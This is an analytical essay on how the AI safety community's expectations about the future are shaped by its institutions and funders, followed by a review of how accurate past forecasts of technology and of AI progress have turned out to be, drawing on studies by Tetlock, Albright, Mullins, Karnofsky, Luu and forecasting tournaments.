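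In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says her team began with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. They looked at who was doing AI safety work and what those people had studied, which was mostly computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics. A seminar notice from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, lists the four channels the team then analysed: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It also describes a separate project on how alignment researchers work. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest.

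80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and AI safety used to score well on neglect because few people worked on it. Someone persuaded by this can join a student group and read what Ahmed calls the canon, which includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Newcomers can then post ideas on forums, where others build on them quickly and without peer review. Ahmed thinks many people mainly want company in which to discuss these subjects without stigma. Some wore effective altruism clothing while denying they were effective altruists.

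Newcomers to AI safety now have a clear route into the field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, directs them to MATS and SPAR for a first project, to conferences and workshops, and to a short list of funders. A person can find a mentor, an audience and a grant without leaving the field. But one of the funders is the British government's AI Security Institute, so the money no longer comes only from sympathetic donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field escaped academia's baggage by building its own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

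A published forecast gives people who have never met a common starting point. Someone who sees a forecast of AGI in 2033 may answer 2030 or 2037, but is less likely to answer 2090. Members of these groups also argue about who should do the forecasting. One forum user, casebash, wrote that forecasting organisations benefit from hiring people with varied opinions, but only if those who worry less about AI don't use what they learn to profit from speeding it up. If funders took this advice, people who expect AI to go well would find it harder to get such jobs, and the organisations' forecasts could become gloomier even if nobody changed their mind.

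Research papers turn the community's broad fears into problems engineers can work on. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), trace this to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). Bostrom had imagined a machine that destroys humanity because it was told only to make paperclips. The 2016 paper presents a related worry as the technical problem of "negative side effects". An engineer can study side effects in a cleaning robot without believing anything about human extinction, so papers can recruit people who don't share the larger picture and may later introduce them to it.

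In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Few funders offer so much for arguments against their own views. But the fund chose the questions, so critics who thought it was asking the wrong ones could not win. FTX collapsed two months later. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, held a smaller contest in 2023 and gave its two first prizes to essays that argued against views common in the community. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years.

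Ahmed and colleagues show how a picture of the future could spread, but they don't measure how far it has spread or compare the field with another, such as astronomy, that also has career advice, conferences, informal papers and prizes. The team was also likely to find effective altruists because it started with the beneficiaries of an effective altruist billionaire. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning from the study about relying on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

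Some evidence points to disagreement within the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected. By contrast, a forum user called aog finds people's views on AGI suspiciously correlated, as if they came more from friends and popular writing than from independent thought.

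Correlated views make a large group less informative than it looks. Suppose a thousand people make forecasts with a typical error of 15 years (one standard deviation), and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. If the errors were independent, the error in the average would be about half a year. With the correlation, it is about 8 years (15 × √0.3), roughly what we would get by averaging three independent people. Surveying ten thousand people instead of a thousand would barely reduce this error. Including people who learned about AI in different places can help more.

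### The split between safety and ethics

AI ethics is the nearest rival community, and its members study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and wrongful arrests. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing until he found that the two communities "despise each other".

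The names do little to explain this. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the natural definition of safety research, which is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That definition would include most of AI ethics, but they argue that it clashes with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

Roytburg and Miller measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

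The two fields supply similar numbers of links, so about half of all collaborations would stay within one field even if authors chose partners without regard to field. The actual share, 83 per cent, is much higher, but other results in the paper show a milder separation. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were connected by a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

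They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But with shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. So most of the fragility comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few very busy people linking everyone else, and has little to do with a feud.

Of the 4,564 authors, 51 per cent used terms from both lists in their papers. This may overstate the overlap, because researchers can use the same keywords without sharing a worldview. Work on ordinary software robustness was also counted as safety, and the conference data exclude forum posts, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The study is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work within their own groups, but it can't show that they picture different futures.

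### The TESCREAL dispute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more hostile account of where the AI field's picture of the future came from. They coined the word TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, like extropians, look forward to humanity's descendants spreading through space. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.

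*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, who drew on the writings of leading figures, journalism about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that the seven TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics through transhumanism and share the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes and preoccupation with intelligence. They also argue that the ideologies' communities overlap and that the ideologies promise either paradise or doom. In their view, these ideologies drive the race to AGI, even though many people in the race don't hold them.

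Some scholars have since built on the thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses it to argue that the "humanity" that AI safety promises to protect leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

Critics reply that tracing an idea's origins doesn't refute it. *Against TESCREALISM*, a polemical blog post from 2023, calls the argument a genetic fallacy for this reason. It adds that effective altruism goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, who was not a eugenicist, and that almost anything looks sinister once someone groups it with something bad.

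*The “TESCREAL” Bungle* argues that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that futurists share. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cost lives. Yet both assume that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will largely determine its course and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread through space. But Brennan, the paper's author, thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of the ideas grouped under the label as accepting them all. In Brennan's view, the real dispute is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

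The critics are right that a forecast could be true even if the ideas behind it came from eugenicists. But Gebru and Torres are also trying to explain why people want to build AGI, and the history is relevant to that. A forecast's origins also matter when our main evidence for it is that other people believe it. If a hundred people expect AGI because they all read the same three books, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the books.

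Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. An engineer can accept or reject this argument without knowing anything about the history of eugenics.

The critics of AI safety have their own institutions. The TESCREAL paper and the study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a 2024 special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. People who choose to write for such an issue probably already agreed on a lot. If shared networks are a reason to discount the safety community's agreement about the future, the same applies to its critics' agreement about that community.

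### Same picture, different temperaments

If institutions shape the field's picture of the future more than personality does, cheerful and anxious people in the same organisation should expect much the same future, rather than different futures, but feel differently about it. The earlier communities seem to fit this pattern. Kahn was a jovial lecturer who thought America could recover from a nuclear war, and Ellsberg didn't expect to live long enough to need a pension, but both saw a Soviet surprise attack as the danger to plan for.

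People also change their opinions of these movements faster than their temperaments are likely to change. Torres told R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, that they were very critical of the movement when they first came across it in the mid-2000s. Torres later became a longtermist philosopher, as Brennan notes, and then one of longtermism's fiercest opponents.

Temperament may still influence who joins such a group and who puts up with it, and a handful of famous people is too small a sample to show how much. If personality is the problem, organisations could hire people with a wider range of temperaments. But that would do little good if the problem lies with institutions, because the new recruits would read the same books, apply to the same funders, and probably come to expect the same future, even if they felt differently about it.

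## How accurate were past experts about technology?

Memorable predictions, such as Gerard O'Neill's space colonies and the extropians' digital money, are a poor sample because people mostly repeat the ones that look foolish or brilliant in hindsight. A few researchers have instead collected large numbers of predictions and checked them against events. They found success rates from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they chose and scored the forecasts.

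### Did it happen at all?

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, so a group that is good at predicting technology can still be bad at predicting how it will affect society.

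Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright reviewed the list with a panel of eight experts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The panel rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, 2016). About 45 per cent were accurate by this standard. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

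Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence looks worse than their hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker but decided they probably didn't, because they gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more likely than that. If they had been right, at least 83 of the 100 should have come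 true.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a much better record. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including the findings of a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology did best, with those about sensing, communication and cyber warfare scoring 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, protection and vehicles.

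The scoring was fairly generous. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as correct if anyone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They left out statements too vague to assess, and they acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that nobody on their list had foreseen. A forecaster could therefore get a perfect score by predicting three obvious weapons, even after missing the one that decides the next war.

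*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) uses the result to argue that armies should forecast technology systematically. Its example is Future Combat Systems, a huge US Army modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Kott thinks the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the necessary technology was still decades away. If so, good forecasts were possible at the time and the Army went ahead anyway, so an organisation can be over-optimistic even when the published forecasts are sound.

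### Did it happen on time?

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used a stricter test. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened no earlier or later than predicted by more than 30 per cent of the forecast's time horizon. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 per cent of longer-range ones.

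The choice of test explains some of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armed drones would be available in 2020, and they appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true, because the technology existed by 2020. Under the other test, the forecast would fail, because the drones had to arrive within seven and a half years of 2020.

Fye et al. examined nine attributes of each forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate on timing. Expert judgement produced the most forecasts that came true at some point, so experts seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

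Open Philanthropy later commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could establish the outcomes of 435. Under the same 30 per cent rule, 48 per cent of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16 per cent of those based on expert opinion.

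Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so this result is weaker evidence against experts than it seems. Some of the forecasts were worded so oddly that the checkers doubted their own reading. One was that soldiers would be using light rocket weapons by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Success rates also varied widely between documents that used the same method. NASA's *Outlook for Space* and a United Nations report on agriculture both relied on quantitative trends, but the first had a success rate of 68 per cent and the second 20 per cent.

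| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Came true or was on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Technology exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
| Fye et al. | Technology forecasts of more than ten years | Within 30% of the time horizon | 14% |
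| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more, on many subjects | Within 30% of the time horizon | 35% |

Studies that use the same scoring rule can still find very different success rates. Of the technology forecasts Mullins assessed, 37 per cent succeeded, more than twice the rate Fye et al. found for long-range forecasts, although the same company did both studies. The studies used different documents, which may be enough to explain the gap. Mullins also found that forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts. However, the rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so the longer forecasts could have been less precise and still succeeded as often.

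Muehlhauser, who ran this line of research at Open Philanthropy, came away disappointed. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists the obstacles to learning from past forecasts. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and few had much incentive to be accurate. Researchers usually have no baseline to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time. Anyone can get a high score by predicting the obvious, so a success rate of 45 per cent could be excellent or dismal, depending on how hard the predictions were.

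### Karnofsky against Luu

The best-known dispute about futurists' records involves the same problems. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) is Holden Karnofsky's response to critics of his claim that AI could make this the most important century in history. The critics had replied that nobody can see that far ahead. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, therefore asked a small research company, Arb Research, to check the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose writers famous for their stories because he hoped to avoid picking people who were famous for having been right.

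Arb Research found hundreds of predictions made at least 30 years ahead and rated their difficulty by how far they departed from what people expected at the time. A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as difficult.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
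| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964, Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would study documents and read books on their phone screens, which was far from obvious at the time.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. A forum post, *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, notes that Luu was arguing against Karnofsky and Arb Research and counts the poor records as evidence against today's attempts to predict the distant future.

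Kurzweil appears in both accounts, and his record shows how much measured accuracy depends on the scoring. An often repeated claim is that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. It counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the figure is still 78 per cent. Luu checked the list the claim cited and got 7 per cent, so leniency about dates can explain only a small part of the gap. The rest must come from disagreement about whether the predicted things had happened at all. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About half of those for 2009 were at least weakly true, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

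Readers of Karnofsky's article argued over single predictions in the same way. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years, which Arb Research marked as wrong. One reader objected that the first satellite went up eight years later, but then found the original passage, which was about hospitals on the Moon for old people. In that context Heinlein probably meant travel for ordinary passengers, which nobody had by 1999. He also predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb Research marked this as correct because of autopilots and similar systems. After the same reader complained, the person who had collected the data agreed to change the mark to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the prediction was wrong.

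Changing the grade of a single prediction moves Heinlein's overall success rate by less than two percentage points. A scoring rule that applies to every prediction has a larger effect. Counting ambiguous cases as failures lowers Asimov's rate from 44 to 35 per cent and Clarke's from 47 to 40 per cent.

The choice of people probably matters even more. Luu's futurists are on Wikipedia's list because they became known for their visions of the future, and startling visions attract more attention than cautious ones. This selection effect would make famous futurists look worse than other people who think about the future. Karnofsky's method has the opposite weakness. One reader pointed out that science fiction may have gone out of print if its predictions soon looked ridiculous, in which case the writers whose books became classics were better forecasters than average.

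Luu also wanted examples of people who did well, and admits in the post to having had to pick them from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, but he did so by betting against other people's rash predictions, so his record gives little information about what the future will be like.

Luu has the better case against the famous futurists, several of whom applied one favourite trend to every subject. But Karnofsky needs to show only that thoughtful people sometimes foresee surprising things decades ahead, and Asimov's record supports that. They disagree largely about how to describe a success rate of 40 or 50 per cent on hard questions. Karnofsky thinks past futurists were often overconfident but still worth listening to, and that seems true of Kahn and Wiener too.

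### Do experts lean one way?

Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasters predicted dates that were too late about as often as dates that were too early. If most experts were too optimistic about how fast technology would advance, too-early dates should have been more common.

But Mullins measured timing error as the number of years between the predicted date and the date the event happened, which excludes forecasts of things that never happened, such as human hibernation. The even balance therefore applies only to technologies that eventually arrived, and over-optimism would be more common if the failures could be included.

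Experts have been too optimistic about energy as well as too pessimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1960 Clarke imagined huge factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century, but none existed by then.

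Experts were also too hopeful about ordinary nuclear power, which already worked. Kahn and Wiener expected fast-breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, to be widely built in the 1980s and 1990s, but only a handful ever supplied electricity. Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 forecast, evidently about nuclear power, that the European Economic Community's capacity would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. That meant growth of nearly 17 per cent a year, and the total would have been slightly more than the whole world's nuclear capacity in 2000.

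Forecasts of the cost of solar power, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast that cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year and none was above 6 per cent, but the actual fall was about 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the cost fell by about 80 per cent, compared with the 23 per cent implied by the average projection. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed wind-energy experts in 2015 and again in 2020, and found that costs had fallen much faster between the two surveys than the experts had predicted.

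Differences between the technologies explain this better than differences between the people. Factories make solar panels by the million, and the price has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time total production doubled, so five doublings cut it to about a third. A nuclear plant is huge and takes years to build, so its builders have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, and regulators may change the rules before they finish. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends would have helped with solar power but given little support to hopes for fusion.

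However, a good trend isn't enough to make a forecast accurate if people don't want to act on it. Asimov predicted large solar power stations in the desert by 2014. Scientific American noted that the stations were slow to arrive for political and economic reasons, not because the technology was missing.

More recent forecasts allow a better test because the same people answered questions about several technologies. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two climate technologies, green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere).

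| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median forecast | Superforecasters' median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ removed by direct air capture, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology, yet both underestimated progress in AI. A general faith in technology would not produce both errors. But the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both subjects, which made them less accurate about climate technology and more accurate about AI.

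On the 38 questions resolved so far, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. In contrast, Wise found that non-experts predicted about as well as experts, but Wise could study only people who had left a record of their predictions, so even the non-experts were probably more interested in technology than most. In the tournament, neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

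When forecasts do lean one way, the forecaster's employer may be the reason. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, predicted more commercial space launches than took place. The agency regulates the industry but also has a legal duty to promote it. New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts 1995 2017* (2026) describes this dual role as a plausible source of optimism, but not as proof that officials exaggerated on purpose.

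### Experts with one big idea

None of these studies measured the forecasters' personalities. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists the nine attributes that Fye et al. examined, which include the technology's maturity and complexity, the type of publication and the part of the world the forecast came from. None of them describes the forecaster. The studies can show that a collection of forecasts was too bold, but to learn whether bold people made them, a researcher would have to find out what the forecasters were like, and many of them are now dead.

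The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a country's growth speeding up or a ruling party losing its majority. He also used a questionnaire about how they think to place them on a scale between two types borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves and change their minds.

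The foxes' probabilities matched events better than the hedgehogs' did. Hedgehogs did worst on longer-range questions in their own speciality, where they knew enough to argue persuasively for their favourite idea and gave extreme probabilities to predictions based on it. Accuracy hardly depended on experts' political views or on whether they were optimists or pessimists about the world. Statistical models that extended past trends were more accurate than even the foxes.

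People often overstate how badly experts did at forecasting. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) points out that Tetlock's earlier study found that experts struggled to outdo well-informed people from other fields, not that they were no better than dart-throwing chimps. That study also provides little evidence about the distant future, because most of its "long-term" forecasts covered three to five years.

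The 2023 paper covers longer-range predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that experts would exaggerate the importance of their own subject, so that specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons would overestimate how many countries were about to build them. The same suspicion applies to anyone whose career focuses on a particular danger.

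The nuclear specialists still beat the generalists. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that they gave fewer false alarms for any given number of correct warnings, so their advantage didn't come simply from raising the alarm about more countries. Specialists on borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that the forecasters had to answer in a hurry, so this is only weak evidence that people who specialize in a danger can be trusted about it, though it does count against dismissing them just because they chose the subject.

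The paper also describes how poor arithmetic can look like a difference in temperament. Suppose three people agree that the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent each year, and that the years are independent. The first correctly calculates the chance of at least one war in a century as 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The second averages the yearly risks, says 1 per cent and seems complacent. The third adds them up, says 100 per cent and seems like an alarmist.

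Luu's findings about technology resemble Tetlock's about politics. The futurists who did badly tended to apply a few big ideas to every subject, such as endless exponential growth or looming environmental disaster, while knowing little about the subject. They did badly whether or not the big idea was right. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. He wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, when the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The more accurate predictors had studied their subjects closely and tended to learn from past mistakes.

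Luu's agreement with Tetlock is largely independent, because Luu read Tetlock's work only after finishing nearly all of the analysis. But Luu both graded the predictions and described the thinking behind them, and it is hard to fairly judge how someone thinks after marking 93 per cent of their predictions wrong. Tetlock's questionnaire is better evidence because the experts described their own thinking.

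Being a hedgehog is a habit of thought, and may not be a lasting trait like neuroticism or openness. It seems possible to train people out of it to some extent. In later tournaments Tetlock helped run, people who looked for evidence against their own views forecast somewhat better, but so did people who had about an hour of training. Those who frequently updated their forecasts did better still. Most of the questions in these tournaments concerned the next few months.

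Tetlock's result is also more about the size of people's errors than their direction. One hedgehog may be certain of endless growth and another of environmental collapse, and the average of their forecasts could be quite sensible. Hedgehogs would bias a field's forecasts in one direction only if most of them shared the same big idea.

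## How accurate have AI researchers and forecasters been about AI?

Several founders of AI research shared the belief that programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules would soon do most of what a human mind does, and they all expected progress to come faster than it did. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

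At least one prominent sceptic of the time was just as wrong. In a talk on AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute contrasts the hopes of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim in 1965 that AI had nearly reached its limit.

Famous predictions are also a poor guide to what most researchers thought. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most seem to have thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. He surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. The founders' optimism may therefore have been typical only of researchers who made bold public statements.

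### The 2012 review and its spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that this range is convenient for researchers, because it is close enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for them to be proved wrong during their careers.

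Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 named a date within five years of their own likely death, so this kind of wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain the predicted dates.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's review was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it to show whether the person was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and when Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 per cent of AGI researchers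 predicted AI was 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of people who worked in neither AI nor futurism.

The review also found that the time horizons of 15 predictions that had already failed were much the same as those of the rest. This is weaker evidence of a lasting error than it seems. If people in every decade most often say "about twenty years", that will also be the most common answer among the failed predictions, whether or not today's forecasters know more.

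### Researchers start to expect too little

More recent forecasts often cover the next few years, so we can score them. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a series of milestones. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that the researchers had expected AI to reach nine of the narrower milestones by early 2023 and that it had reached ten.

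Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The researchers did only slightly better, at 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times later (0.26) or sooner (0.29), so, unlike the founders, they showed no clear lean towards early dates.

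Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, especially on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual MATH score was at the far upper end of the range they had thought possible.

Researchers' forecasts then improved. In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following summer, which he reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below what he expected, and the result on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, had a month longer and could read his predictions, but underestimated progress by more than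 the others. If temperament had caused the researchers' errors, one large surprise probably wouldn't have corrected them so quickly.

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results with what happened.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
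|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if a single advance decided all four, the chance would equal that of the least likely result, 2.3 per cent for superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for experts. In either case, the experts gave the combined outcome a higher chance than the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it unlikely.

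The people who knew most about AI expected more progress than skilled generalists did, but still underestimated it. That error is hard to explain by saying that people who enter the field are too optimistic.

### A year of forecasts by enthusiasts

Participants in the tournament had varied views on AI, but most of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey at the start of 2025 had views common among AI safety researchers. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, says respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

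| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
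| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

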